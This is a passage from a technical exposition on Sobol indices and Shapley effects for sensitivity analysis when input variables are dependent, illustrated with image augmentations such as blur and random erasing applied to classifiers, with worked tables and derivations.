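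The switch's total index is the easiest to misread. It is zero because the program records the strength in a way that leaves the switch with no information to add once the strength is known. The index would therefore be zero for any network, even one that blurring harms. In any spike-and-slab model that lists switches and strengths as separate variables, every switch whose transformation has a strength will have a total index of zero.

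Kucherenko and colleagues explain that under dependence, a variable's first-order index includes what the variable reveals about the others, while its total index leaves out what the others reveal about it. Information that two variables share therefore counts in both first-order indices and in neither total index. In the example, both variables reveal whether the blur is on, which accounts for 9/11 of the variance, so each variable's first-order index exceeds its total index by 9/11.

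### Ignoring or fixing a variable

When the inputs are independent, an analyst can ignore a variable whose total index is near zero. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, show how far this rule holds for dependent inputs. They prove that, with or without dependence, the total index of X_u is the smallest mean squared error, divided by Var(Y), of any approximation that does not use X_u. In the blur example, the switch's total index is zero because a formula that uses only the strength can reproduce the output exactly.

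Fixing the switch is different from leaving it out of a formula. If the analyst fixes it at 1 and keeps the recorded strengths, g × s still gives the right output every time. But fixing it at 0 makes the output always 0, with an error of 20/11, even though the total index is zero. This combines an "off" switch with strengths of 1 and 2, which never happens in the original program. Hart and Gremaud find that the error from fixing a variable can be large when fixing it makes rare combinations more common, so they could not give a tight upper limit on the error without further assumptions.

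Small total indices can also mislead an analyst who considers several variables together. With independent inputs, the total index of a group is never greater than the sum of its members' total indices. In the blur example, where the inputs are dependent, the two total indices sum to 2/11, but the total index of the pair is 1, because an analyst who knows neither variable knows nothing about the output. The problem is worse when a random severity setting determines several strengths. Each strength then has a total index of zero, because any of the others determines it, and an analyst who dropped every variable with a small index would drop them all.

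A large first-order index can be equally misleading. Iooss and Prieur consider an output Y = X_1 and a second variable X_2 that the model doesn't use. Both variables are normally distributed, with correlation ρ between them. X_2 has a total index of 0 but a first-order index of ρ², so with a correlation of 0.8 it appears to explain 64 per cent of the variance. If darkness and noise were correlated in this way, a network that responded only to darkness would seem sensitive to noise. The zero total index is a useful warning because it shows that the other variables already contain all the information that noise provides about the output.

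### Loss of orthogonality

The formulas of the Hoeffding decomposition still produce terms that add up to the output when the inputs are dependent. For the blur example with recorded zeros, they give:

| g | s | Y | Constant | Effect of g | Effect of s | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | −3/4 | −3/4 | +3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | +3/4 | +1/4 | −3/4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3/4 | +3/4 | +5/4 | −3/4 |

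The interaction term is now the effect of the switch with its sign reversed. The strength's effect already includes the difference between blur and no blur, so the switch's effect adds it a second time and the interaction term cancels the duplicate. The three terms are not orthogonal, because their variances add up to 29/16 (9/16 each for the switch and the interaction, 11/16 for the strength), while the variance of Y is only 11/16.

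Owen and Prieur show the same thing with two normally distributed variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of ρ. The output is Y = β_1X_1 + β_2X_2, so there is no interaction in the response. But knowing X_1 changes the expected value of X_2 to ρX_1, and the decomposition becomes:

f_1 = (β_1 + β_2ρ)X_1

f_2 = (β_2 + β_1ρ)X_2

f_12 = −β_2ρX_1 − β_1ρX_2

Each single effect includes part of the other variable's influence, and f_12 subtracts the excess. f_12 looks like an interaction but results entirely from the correlation. With both weights equal to 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance of Y is 3. The single effects are 1.5X_1 and 1.5X_2, with a variance of 2.25 each, and f_12 has a variance of 0.75. These three variances sum to 5.25, and the cross terms reduce the total to 3.

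The shares sum to 1 again if each term's covariance with the output replaces its variance. Hart and Gremaud show that in this example each single effect then has a share of (1 + ρ)/2, and f_12 has a share of −ρ. With ρ = 0.5, these are 0.75, 0.75 and −0.5. The blur example gives 9/11 for the switch, 1 for the strength and −9/11 for their interaction. These shares are no easier to interpret than the original indices, because a negative number cannot be a part of the variance.

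A negative correlation is harder to notice because the results look ordinary. With ρ = −0.5, the formulas of Iooss and Prieur give each variable a first-order index of 0.25 and a total index of 0.75, so the first-order indices sum to 0.5 and the total indices to 1.5. If the variables were independent, these sums would mean that half the variance came from an interaction, but there is no interaction here.

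Limits on combining transformations can produce this pattern. In the earlier example, a program never both blurred and erased a picture, and the three allowed combinations were equally likely. An untouched picture scored 0.9, and either transformation lowered the score to 0.7. The two switches have a correlation of −0.5. The blur switch alone explains 0.0022 of the score's variance of 0.0089. The first-order indices are again 0.25 and the total indices 0.75. An analyst who forgot about the limit would conclude that blur and erasing interact strongly, although the data contain no evidence about what happens when both are on.

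### Impossible combinations in pick-freeze sampling

So far, the indices have been exact. Estimating them by pick-freeze sampling adds another error. Owen and Prieur use the same distribution to illustrate the difficulty: if one switch is on, the other has to be off, so there is no other value to pick for it. Swapping columns ignores this restriction. Suppose that a row of table A has only blur and the same row of table B has only erasing:

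| Row from | Blur | Erasing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A, with blur taken from B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A, with erasing taken from B | 1 | 1 | unknown |

Every row of A and B is a valid combination, but the swapped row at the end is not. Each switch is on a third of the time, and a swapped row takes its two values from independent draws, so both switches are on in one out of nine swapped rows.

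The network's score for these pictures affects the estimates even though it has nothing to do with the input distribution. Suppose that the two transformations do not interact, so that a picture with both would score 0.5. With enough samples, the estimators from the previous section would settle on a first-order index of 0.5 and a total index of 1 for blur. If the network instead failed badly on such pictures and gave them a score of 0.1, the results would be −3 and 3:

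| Score with both transformations | First-order estimate for blur | Total estimate for blur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −3 | 3 |
| Correct values, whatever the score | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both indices must lie between 0 and 1, so an analyst would see that −3 and 3 are wrong but would not notice the error in 0.5 and 1. Drawing more samples does not help, because the estimates converge to the wrong values.

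An impossible combination can cause an error even when the resulting picture looks normal. In the blur example with recorded zeros, swapping the switch's value can pair "off" with a strength of 2, and the program then leaves the picture unblurred. The estimated total index of the switch would still approach 5/11, although the correct value is 0. The index was 10/11 when the program drew the strength independently.

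For Random Erasing, a swap could combine one rectangle's size with another's position, producing a rectangle that doesn't fit in the image. The result would then depend on whether the code cut the rectangle off, reported an error or drew a new one. To estimate the indices as defined, the analyst has to use conditional sampling, which means redrawing the other variables from their distribution given the frozen ones.

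## Designs and decompositions that keep Sobol indices usable

An analyst who writes the program that alters the pictures can often remove the dependence between its variables without changing the pictures. If that is impossible, the analyst can still use Sobol indices by treating dependent variables as a group, using a different decomposition, transforming the variables, or keeping the ordinary indices and interpreting them more narrowly.

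### Drawing the variables independently

In the blur example, recording a strength of 0 for every unblurred picture lowered the switch's total index from 10/11 to 0, although the network received the same pictures. The analyst can avoid this by having the program draw a strength for every picture, even when the blur is off.

A latent strength is one that the program draws but may not use. Any spike-and-slab model can have one. For example, the program can draw a rotation angle from the usual range for every picture but apply it only when the switch is on. The switch and the angle are then independent, and pick-freeze sampling works because any angle can be paired with either switch setting. The angle's indices describe the rotation that the program would apply if the switch were on, so they tend to be small when the switch is usually off.

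Some geometric limits allow a similar change. To keep an erased rectangle inside the picture, the program can sample its position as a fraction of the space the rectangle leaves. A rectangle half as wide as the picture can move sideways by half the picture's width, and a fraction of 0.5 centers it. Every fraction is possible with every size, and the Sobol index for position then refers to this relative position.

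Kharyuk and colleagues added switches to avoid pictures with too many transformations. Independent switches can mostly do this if each is rarely on. With five transformations, each on a fifth of the time, a picture gets one on average, and about 6 per cent get more than two. A strict cap of two would make the switches dependent for little benefit. The variance shares depend on how often each switch is on, so the analyst should report those probabilities with the results.

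The order of the transformations can also be an independent variable, as in the design Kharyuk and colleagues used for their Sobol indices. Their set of five transformations had 120 possible orders, and their set of seven had 5,040. The number is smaller if some transformations can be swapped without changing the image. Transformations with no adjustable setting, such as a horizontal flip, had only an on/off switch as a variable, so they created no dependence between a switch and a strength.

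Redesign does not help if the dependence is part of what the analyst wants to study, as with darkness and noise in night photographs. Redesign can also change what the indices measure. For example, RandAugment picks two transformations independently for each picture, so an analyst could calculate valid Sobol indices for "first pick" and "second pick", but neither would show how much of the variance is due to rotation.

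### Independent masks for image regions

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) used an independent design to find which parts of a picture matter to a classifier. They divided each picture into an 11 by 11 grid and gave each of the 121 regions its own random number between 0 and 1. At 1 the region stayed unchanged, at 0 it became a fixed colour such as black, and values in between faded it partway to that colour. Neighbouring regions of a photograph are closely related, but the numbers controlling the fading were independent, so the ordinary theory of Sobol indices applied.

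The researchers estimated a total index for each region by pick-freeze sampling, which took 3,936 runs of the network per picture. They then removed the pixels the method ranked highest and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. On 2,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet50V2, the method scored 0.121 (lower is better). RISE, a method that hides random regions, scored 0.127 with about twice as many runs. The best method with access to the network's internals scored 0.123.

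Fel and colleagues also partly addressed the lack of a sign in variance-based measures by hiding each region on its own, noting whether the score rose or fell, and attaching that sign to the region's total index. On the Pascal VOC photographs, which often show several objects, the highest-ranked pixel fell on the right object more often with signs for one network (89.8 per cent, against 87.7 without) but less often for another (86.7 against 89.6). In the pixel-removal test on ResNet50V2, the signed version did worse than the unsigned one.

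An independent design can still be a poor one. In one experiment with text, the masks removed half the words of a film review on average, often including words critical to the classifier's decision. For the language model BERT, both versions of the Sobol method scored worse (0.598 and 0.662) than removing one word at a time (0.531), where lower is better. Removing far fewer words improved the Sobol score to 0.527.

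### Whole transformations as single variables

If the variables inside a transformation are dependent but the transformations are independent of each other, the analyst can treat each transformation as one variable. The spike-and-slab model of Kharyuk and colleagues has this structure. With v_i for the number that sets the switch of transformation i and θ_i for its strength, the joint distribution is

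p(class) × p(data set) × p(order) × p(v_1, θ_1) × … × p(v_d, θ_d)

Each switch and its strength appear together in one factor, so the pair for rotation is independent of the pair for blur. The Hoeffding decomposition allows a variable to be a vector, so it works if each pair counts as one variable.

Broto, Bachoc and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* that the Sobol indices of independent groups are never negative and that pick-freeze sampling can estimate them. If a transformation's on/off switch and its strength form one group, the sampling swaps them together, so it never pairs "off" with the strength of a transformation that was on.

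Kharyuk and colleagues merged each transformation's switch with its strength before analysing the results, so the variables they compared were independent of each other. Ordinary Sobol indices for whole transformations would therefore also have been valid. This weakens their argument for using Shapley values, which was that switches and strengths are dependent.

To see how grouping works, suppose that the program in the blur example also erases part of the picture half the time, independently of the blur. Erasing costs the classifier one point and doubles the points it loses to blur. If B is the loss from blur alone (0, 1 or 2) and E is 1 when erasing is on, the total loss is

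Y = (1 + B)(1 + E) − 1

This is a product of independent factors minus a constant, so the earlier formula for products gives the shares:

| | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blur (switch and strength together) | 99/64 | 0.62 |
| Erasing | 49/64 | 0.31 |
| Interaction of blur and erasing | 11/64 | 0.07 |
| Total | 159/64 | 1 |

These shares are the same whether the program records a strength of 0 for unblurred pictures or draws a latent strength. If it records 0, the first-order index is 81/159 for the blur switch and 99/159 for the strength. Their sum exceeds the index for blur as a whole, which is also 99/159, but this double counting does not affect the index for erasing.

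The analyst can still split the share for blur by starting with the switch. Whether the blur is on explains 81/159 of the variance, and adding its strength explains another 18/159. The split depends on this order, which is reasonable because the program decides whether to blur before it decides how strongly.

Iooss and Prieur consider grouping unsatisfactory because an analyst may need indices for individual variables. This matters less for image transformations, since analysts usually want to know how much a whole transformation, such as blur, matters. A more serious limit is that groups can become too large to be useful. A cap on the number of transformations links all the switches, and a random severity setting links all the strengths. The only independent group may then contain every variable and have an index of 1. Grouping can also be used with Shapley effects, where it can change the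 shares given to the other variables.

### A decomposition for dependent variables

With dependent inputs, the ordinary Hoeffding formulas can produce an interaction term even when the network's response has no interaction. Stone (1994) and later Hooker developed a decomposition that avoids this. It requires each effect to be orthogonal only to the effects of smaller subsets of its variables. For example, the interaction f_12 must be orthogonal to f_1 and f_2, but f_1 and f_2 may be correlated.

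In *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur used this decomposition to define new sensitivity indices:

S_u = [Var(f_u) + sum of Cov(f_u, f_v)] / Var(Y)

The sum covers every set v that neither contains u nor lies inside it. These indices always sum to 1, and they equal the ordinary variance shares V_u/Var(Y) when the inputs are independent. The effects are harder to calculate because they are no longer simple differences between conditional expectations. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) describes a numerical method that builds the effects from basis functions and solves systems of linear equations to make them orthogonal where necessary.

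One drawback is that an index can be negative. Suppose that a program blurs half its pictures and sharpens half, but usually does both or neither: 40 per cent of pictures get both, 40 per cent get neither, 10 per cent get only blur and 10 per cent only sharpening. Blur costs the classifier three points and sharpening recovers one, with no interaction. The effect of blur has a variance of 2.25, the effect of sharpening has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.45. The variance of the output is 2.25 + 0.25 − 0.90 = 1.6, so the indices are:

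Blur: (2.25 − 0.45) / 1.6 = 1.125

Sharpening: (0.25 − 0.45) / 1.6 = −0.125

Sharpening has a negative index because it mostly accompanies blur and offsets some of its effect, which reduces the variance. But −12.5 per cent cannot be a share of the variance, and it makes ranking difficult. As Owen and Prieur point out, a variable that the function does not use gets an index of 0, which would rank it above sharpening here.

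The other drawback is a restriction on the input distribution. Chastaing and her co-authors assume that, for every way of dividing the variables into two groups,

p(x) ≥ M × p(x_u) × p(x_-u)

for some constant M greater than 0. In other words, no combination can be more than a fixed number of times rarer than it would be if the groups were independent. Owen and Prieur describe this as forbidding "holes", meaning combinations that never occur although each of their parts does. A program that never both blurs and erases has such a hole. So does a program that records a strength of 0 whenever a transformation is off.

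Correlated normal variables fail the condition even though every combination of values is possible. With a correlation of 0.5, having one variable three standard deviations above its mean and the other three below is about 7,000 times less likely than under independence. This ratio grows without limit further out, so no constant M works. The problem matters less for image transformations because their strengths usually have a limited range. The condition holds if the joint density stays between two positive bounds, as it does for a correlated normal distribution with its tails cut off.

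Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove that a unique decomposition exists under two weaker conditions. The first, "non-perfect functional dependence", requires roughly that no group of variables completely determines a variable outside it. The second, "non-degenerate stochastic dependence", limits how strongly functions of different groups may be correlated. Including both a transformation's on/off switch and its recorded strength still violates the first condition, because the strength determines whether the switch is on.

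The program that never both blurs and erases meets these conditions. It produces only three combinations, and a constant plus one effect for each switch can match any three scores exactly. The interaction term is therefore zero for any network, and in the earlier example blur and erasing each get an index of 0.5. To learn whether they interact, the analyst must run the network on pictures with both. Il Idrissi and colleagues propose measuring "pure interaction" in a similar way, using the Sobol indices of an independent version of the inputs. They say estimation is the main obstacle to using their indices in practice.

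### An explicit solution for switches

If every variable is a switch and every combination can occur, the decomposition has an explicit form. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, give one function for each set of switches:

ψ_S = ±1 / (2^k × p_S)

Here k is the number of switches in S, and p_S is the probability of their current settings. The sign is positive if an even number of those switches are on and negative otherwise. Each effect is one of these functions multiplied by a coefficient, and the analyst finds the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations.

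Suppose that the program blurs and sharpens with the same probabilities as before, but that sharpening now costs one point on a picture without blur and recovers one on a blurred picture. The function for the pair of switches equals 0.625 when both have the same setting and −2.5 when they differ. The larger value for the rarer combinations makes the function average to zero at each setting of either switch. Its coefficient is −0.32, which gives the last column of this table:

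| Blur | Sharpening | Probability | Points lost | Constant | Effect of blur | Effect of sharpening | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| On | Off | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 | +1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Off | On | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | −1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| On | On | 0.4 | 2 | 1.2 | +1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Blur accounts for 86 per cent of the variance and the interaction for 14 per cent. Sharpening has no effect of its own because it loses a point without blur and recovers a point with blur, and the two cancel out. No index is negative here, but the method can produce negative ones. It would give −0.125 for sharpening in the earlier version, where the two transformations did not interact.

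The calculation needs the network's average output for every combination of switches. This is easy for five switches, which have 32 combinations, but 14 switches have 16,384. The method can handle transformation strengths only if the analyst reduces them to two levels or averages over them.

A cap also causes problems because it prevents some combinations from occurring. For such cases, Ferrere and colleagues suggest a regression that penalises large coefficients. They call this a heuristic and say that no standard extension yet identifies a single best decomposition. The result therefore depends partly on the penalty.

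### The Rosenblatt transform

Another approach turns the dependent variables into independent ones and calculates ordinary Sobol indices for those. The Rosenblatt transform converts the variables one at a time, replacing the first with its percentile and each later one with its percentile among cases with the same values of the earlier ones. If darkness comes first and noise second, a picture's noise might be at the 90th percentile among equally dark pictures. This percentile is independent of darkness because it is equally likely to take any value however dark the picture is.

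Mara, Tarantola and Annoni used the transform to define four indices for each variable, which Iooss and Prieur describe. When a variable comes first in the transform's order, its first-order and total indices are called "full" and include the effects of its dependence on the other variables. When it comes last, they are called "independent" and include only the effects of the part of it that can't be predicted from the others.

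Let X_1 be darkness and X_2 noise, both normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Suppose that each harms the classifier and that they interact:

Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2

Noise equals half the darkness plus an independent remainder, Z, with a variance of 0.75. Substituting X_2 = 0.5X_1 + Z gives

Y = 1.5X_1 + 0.5X_1² + Z + X_1Z

Since X_1 and Z are independent, the variances add up. Darkness contributes 2.75, the remainder of the noise 0.75, and their interaction 0.75, for a total of 4.25. The full first-order index of darkness is therefore 2.75/4.25 = 11/17, and its full total index is 3.5/4.25 = 14/17. Repeating the calculation with noise first gives the independent indices of darkness:

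| Darkness | Full | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 11/17 | 3/17 |
| Total index | 14/17 | 6/17 |

Noise has the same four indices because the formula treats the two variables alike. Darkness explains 11/17 of the variance if we include the information it provides about noise, but the part of darkness that cannot be predicted from noise explains only 3/17 on its own. Within each column, the difference between the two rows is due to interaction.

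Iooss and Prieur note that the full first-order index equals the ordinary first-order index, and the independent total index equals the ordinary total index. The previous section's main comparison, between first-order and total indices under dependence, therefore changed both whether shared information counts and whether interactions count, two effects that the four indices separate.

The weakness of this approach is that it produces different independent variables for different orders, and d variables have d! possible orders, or 120 for five variables. Chastaing and her co-authors object that an earlier method for removing correlations also gives different variables for different orders. Sometimes there is a natural order. For example, poor light causes noise in a camera, so darkness might reasonably come first. But an analyst who samples brightness and contrast together may have no reason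 to put either first.

The definitions also assume continuous variables, so they do not strictly apply to switches, but the same idea still works when the switch comes first. If the program in the blur example sets the switch first, the remaining variable is a choice between weak and strong, which matters only when the blur is on. This choice is again the latent strength. If the recorded strength comes first, it also determines the switch, so the switch adds nothing.

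### Prediction gain and deletion loss

An analyst who cannot change the design can still use the ordinary closed and total indices, but not as shares of the variance. Both indices can be interpreted in terms of prediction. Without any information about the transformations, the best prediction of Y is its mean, and the mean squared error is Var(Y). The closed index is the fraction of this error that learning the variables in u removes, so it can be called their prediction gain.

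Hart and Gremaud proved that the total index is the smallest error, as a fraction of Var(Y), that one can achieve without the variables in u, so it can be called the deletion loss. An engineer who can record only one condition for each photograph should choose the one with the largest prediction gain. An engineer who already records several conditions and wants to drop one should drop the one with the smallest deletion loss. Both recommendations hold whether or not the conditions are dependent.

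The two questions can have very different answers. Hart and Gremaud give an example with five correlated normal variables:

Y = 20X_1 + 16X_2 + 12X_3 + 10X_4 + 4X_5

With the strongest correlations tested, the deletion loss is 0.0087 for X_1 and 0.0196 for X_2. X_1 has the largest weight in the formula, but the other variables predict it so well that deleting it loses almost nothing. Deleting both X_1 and X_2 gives a loss of 0.4228, about 15 times the sum of the separate losses.

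Hart and Gremaud suggest estimating the total index of each variable, checking which variables are dependent, and then estimating the total index of any group the analyst might want to drop. They also advise against replacing a dropped variable with its overall mean. Its expected value given the remaining variables is usually better because it accounts for the dependence. For example, if a simulation of night photographs drops its separate noise setting, it should still add more noise to darker pictures.

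This approach works best for simplifying a model. Hart and Gremaud acknowledge that it can fail to identify the most important variables, since strong dependence can give every variable a small total index. Replacing variance with another measure still requires a choice between gain (first-order indices) and loss (total indices). For example, Larsen and Alexanderian (2026) also define the two indices separately for correlated inputs in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*.

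## How Shapley effects divide the variance

Prediction gain is the share of the output variance that a variable explains when no other variable is known, and deletion loss is the share it adds when all the others are known. A Shapley effect averages these two shares with the shares the variable adds when only some of the others are known. Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1 for any input distribution.

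### From team earnings to explained variance

The d transformation variables are the players in a cooperative game, and the worth of a set u is its closed index, S(u). The empty set is worth 0, and the full set is worth 1 if it includes every source of variation. For this reason, Owen and Prieur treat the error term of a noisy regression as one more variable.

Suppose that the analyst learns the values of the variables one at a time. Each new variable gets credit for the rise in explained variance when it arrives. That credit depends on which variables the analyst already knows, so the Shapley effect averages it over all d! possible orders:

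Sh_i = (1/d!) × sum over all orders of [S(u ∪ {i}) − S(u)]

Here u is the set of variables that come before i in the order, and u ∪ {i} is the same set with i added. Many orders share the same u, and collecting them gives an equivalent formula with one term for each set:

Sh_i = sum over all sets u without i of [|u|! × (d − |u| − 1)! / d!] × [S(u ∪ {i}) − S(u)]

The weight is the fraction of orderings of the variables in which exactly the members of u come before i. With three variables, the weight is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two variables that could alone precede i, and 1/3 when i comes last.

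A variable receives its first-order index as credit when it comes first in the order and its total index when it comes last. With d variables, each position has a weight of 1/d. The Shapley effect for two variables is therefore the average of the first-order and total indices, whatever the input distribution. With five variables, these two indices together have two fifths of the weight.

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had already described a measure of this kind in 1980, for dividing the explained variance of a regression among correlated predictors. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* illustrates it with two overlapping circles, one for each predictor. Of two other common measures, the squared standardised coefficient counts the overlap twice and the squared semi-partial correlation leaves it out. The 1980 measure averages over the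 orders in which predictors can be added to the regression, which gives each predictor half of the overlap.

### The blur example

In the blur example with recorded zeros, the switch alone explains 9/11 of the variance, and the recorded strength alone explains all of it. If the switch is added first, it is credited with 9/11 and the strength with the remaining 2/11. If the strength is added first, it is credited with all of the variance and the switch with none. The Shapley effects are the averages over these two orders, 9/22 for the switch and 13/22 for the strength. Each is also the average of that variable's first-order and total indices, which are 9/11 and 0 for the switch and 1 and 2/11 for the strength.

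When the program draws a strength independently for every picture, the same calculation gives 19/22 for the switch and 3/22 for the strength. Recording a strength of zero when the blur is off moves 10/22 of the variance from the switch to the strength, because the strength then also indicates whether the blur is on.

The earlier version of this program that also erases part of the picture shows the calculation with three variables. In units of 1/159 of the variance, the closed indices with recorded zeros are 81 for the switch, 99 for the strength and 49 for erasing. The switch and strength together explain 99, the switch and erasing 139, and the strength and erasing all 159. The six orders give these credits:

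| Order | Switch | Strength | Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, strength, erasing | 81 | 18 | 60 |
| Switch, erasing, strength | 81 | 20 | 58 |
| Strength, switch, erasing | 0 | 99 | 60 |
| Strength, erasing, switch | 0 | 99 | 60 |
| Erasing, switch, strength | 90 | 20 | 49 |
| Erasing, strength, switch | 0 | 110 | 49 |
| Average | 42 | 61 | 56 |

Every row adds up to 159. If the analyst merges the switch and the strength into one variable, as Kharyuk and colleagues did, only two orders remain. Erasing's share is then the average of 49 and 60, or 54.5, and blur's is 104.5 instead of 42 + 61 = 103. So the choice of players changes the result, even for a transformation independent of the merged variables, though the change here is small.

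### The four axioms

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a team's worth satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the worth of the full team. Symmetry gives two players equal shares if they add the same amount to every group that contains neither. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any group. Additivity requires each player's share under the sum of two value functions to equal the sum of the player's shares under each function.

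For explained variance, the null-player axiom does not guarantee a zero share for a variable that the network ignores, because that variable can still help predict the output if it depends on other variables. Additivity is useful for studying many neurons at once. If an analyst adds the variance a set explains in one neuron to the variance it explains in another, each variable's share of the combined variance is the sum of its shares for the two neurons. This differs from analysing the sum of the two activations, whose variance also depends on how they vary together.

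*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) also describes the Shapley value as the only efficient division with "balanced contributions", which means that for any two players, removing either one changes the other's share by the same amount. In the blur example with recorded zeros, the switch would get 9/11 if it were the only variable listed, and the strength would get 1 if it were the only one. Listing both lowers each share by 9/22.

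Treating every order equally can also be a weakness. Herin and colleagues quote Shapley's description of the value as an assessment based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". The blur program has such an organization because it sets the switch first. That order alone would give the switch 9/11 of the variance, but the Shapley effect gives it half as much because it weights the reverse order equally.

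### Why the shares are non-negative and sum to 1

No Shapley effect can be negative if learning another variable never reduces the explained variance. To prove this, let m be the expected output when the analyst knows X_u and X_i, that is, m = E[Y | X_u, X_i]. Averaging m over X_i while X_u stays known gives E[Y | X_u]. The law of total variance for m is then:

Var(E[Y | X_u, X_i]) = Var(E[Y | X_u]) + E[Var(m | X_u)]

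The last term is an average of variances, so it cannot be negative. Every credit is therefore at least zero, and so is their average.

It is easier to prove that the Shapley effects add up to 1. In the order 1, 2, 3, the credits are S(1), S(1,2) − S(1) and S(1,2,3) − S(1,2). When they are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving S(1,2,3), which is 1. The same happens in every order, so the average credits also add up to 1.

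Neither proof assumes independence. Averaging m over X_i uses the distribution of X_i given X_u. This equals the marginal distribution of X_i when the inputs are independent, but the proof does not require that. The sum adds successive increases in explained variance, not the variances of separate effects, so it does not need the orthogonality that the Hoeffding decomposition requires. Estimating the effects does require conditional sampling when the inputs are dependent.

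For the earlier program with generalised Sobol indices of 1.125 for blur and −0.125 for sharpening, the closed indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The Shapley effect of blur is therefore (0.9 + 1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.9, and the effect of sharpening is the remaining 0.1. Unlike the generalised indices, both effects lie between 0 and 1, so they can be read as shares of the variance.

### Two value functions with the same result

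The total index, T(u), can replace the closed index as the value function. Since T(u) = 1 − S(−u), where −u is the set of variables outside u, the worth rises by this amount when i joins u:

T(u ∪ {i}) − T(u) = S(−u) − S(−(u ∪ {i}))

The right-hand side is the increase in the closed index when i is added to the variables that come after it in the order. Those variables come before i in the reverse order, so the total index in one order gives the same credits as the closed index in the reverse order. The average includes every order and its reverse, so both value functions give the same Shapley effects. Owen and Prieur credit this result to Song and colleagues.

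The blur example with recorded zeros shows the exchange:

| Order | Switch, closed | Strength, closed | Switch, total | Strength, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch first | 9/11 | 2/11 | 0 | 1 |
| Strength first | 0 | 1 | 9/11 | 2/11 |
| Average | 9/22 | 13/22 | 9/22 | 13/22 |

Herin and colleagues compare the two calculations to forward selection in regression, which adds variables to an empty model, and backward selection, which removes them from a full one. They also note that the two value functions may give different results if the orders are weighted in other ways. If an analyst used only the order with the switch first, the switch would get 9/11 with the closed index and 0 with the total index.

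*Sensitivity Analysis with Shapley Effects* (Plischke, 2022) gives a third formula for the Shapley value, a weighted sum of S(u) − S(−u) over the sets u that contain i. Replacing S with T doesn't change the sum, because T(u) − T(−u) = [1 − S(−u)] − [1 − S(u)] = S(u) − S(−u). The two value functions therefore give the same Shapley effects, and the choice between them affects only how the analyst estimates those effects.

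### Equal shares of each interaction

With independent inputs, the Shapley effects have a much simpler form. The closed index S(u) is then the sum of the Hoeffding variance shares, V_v/Var(Y), of the subsets v of u. As the analyst learns the variables one by one, the term for v enters this sum when the last member of v arrives, and that variable gets credit for the whole term. Each member of v comes last in the same number of orders, so on average each gets an equal part:

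Sh_i = sum over all sets v containing i of V_v / (|v| × Var(Y))

Owen proved this in 2014. A variable's Shapley effect includes all of its own effect, half of each of its interactions with one other variable, a third of each of its interactions with two others, and so on. In the blur example with an independent strength, the interaction accounts for 1/11 of the variance. The switch gets 9/11 + 1/22 = 19/22 and the strength gets 1/11 + 1/22 = 3/22, as before. The two switches that each invert a picture's colours affect the output only through their interaction, so each gets 1/2.

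The formula also shows how Shapley effects relate to Sobol indices. The first-order index leaves out the variable's interactions and the total index counts each of them in full, while the Shapley effect counts a part of each. For independent inputs, therefore:

first-order index ≤ Shapley effect ≤ total index

In *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020) give a tighter upper bound on the Shapley effect, the average of the first-order and total indices. The bound holds because a variable never gets more than half of an interaction. The Shapley effect equals this average when the variable is in no interaction of three or more variables.

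The weld photographs that Bahr and colleagues tested, with independent brightness, rotation and tilt, come close to this case. Dividing their interactions equally gives:

| | Brightness | Rotation | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.370 |
| Shapley effect | 0.287 | 0.193 | 0.519 |
| Average of first-order and total | 0.298 | 0.204 | 0.530 |
| Total index | 0.424 | 0.297 | 0.689 |

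Each Shapley effect is about 0.01 below the average because of the interaction among all three variables, which explains 0.061 of the variance. Plischke and colleagues also note that if all the first-order and total indices add up to 2, only interactions between pairs are possible. Here they add up to 2.061, and the extra 0.061 is the three-way interaction.

When the inputs are independent, each input's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices, so it adds little if those two are close. Plischke and colleagues conclude that one needs to compute Shapley effects only if the two indices are far apart or the inputs are dependent.

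### When the bound fails

With dependent inputs, the first-order index can be larger than the total index, so the original bound can fail. In the blur example with recorded zeros, the strength has a total index of 2/11, a Shapley effect of 13/22 and a first-order index of 1. The Shapley effect still lies between the other two, as it always does when there are only two variables.

Iooss and Prieur call this the "sandwich effect" and examine it for sums of two normally distributed variables. If one variable has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 2, the first-order index is the smallest of the three and the total index the largest only for correlations between −0.8 and 0. For all other correlations, the order is reversed. The sandwich effect also holds for a model with three inputs if one of them is independent of the other two and does not interact with them.

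It can fail when a third variable interacts with one of two correlated variables. Iooss and Prieur show this with three normally distributed variables, each of which can have mean 0 and variance 1:

Y = X_1 + X_2X_3

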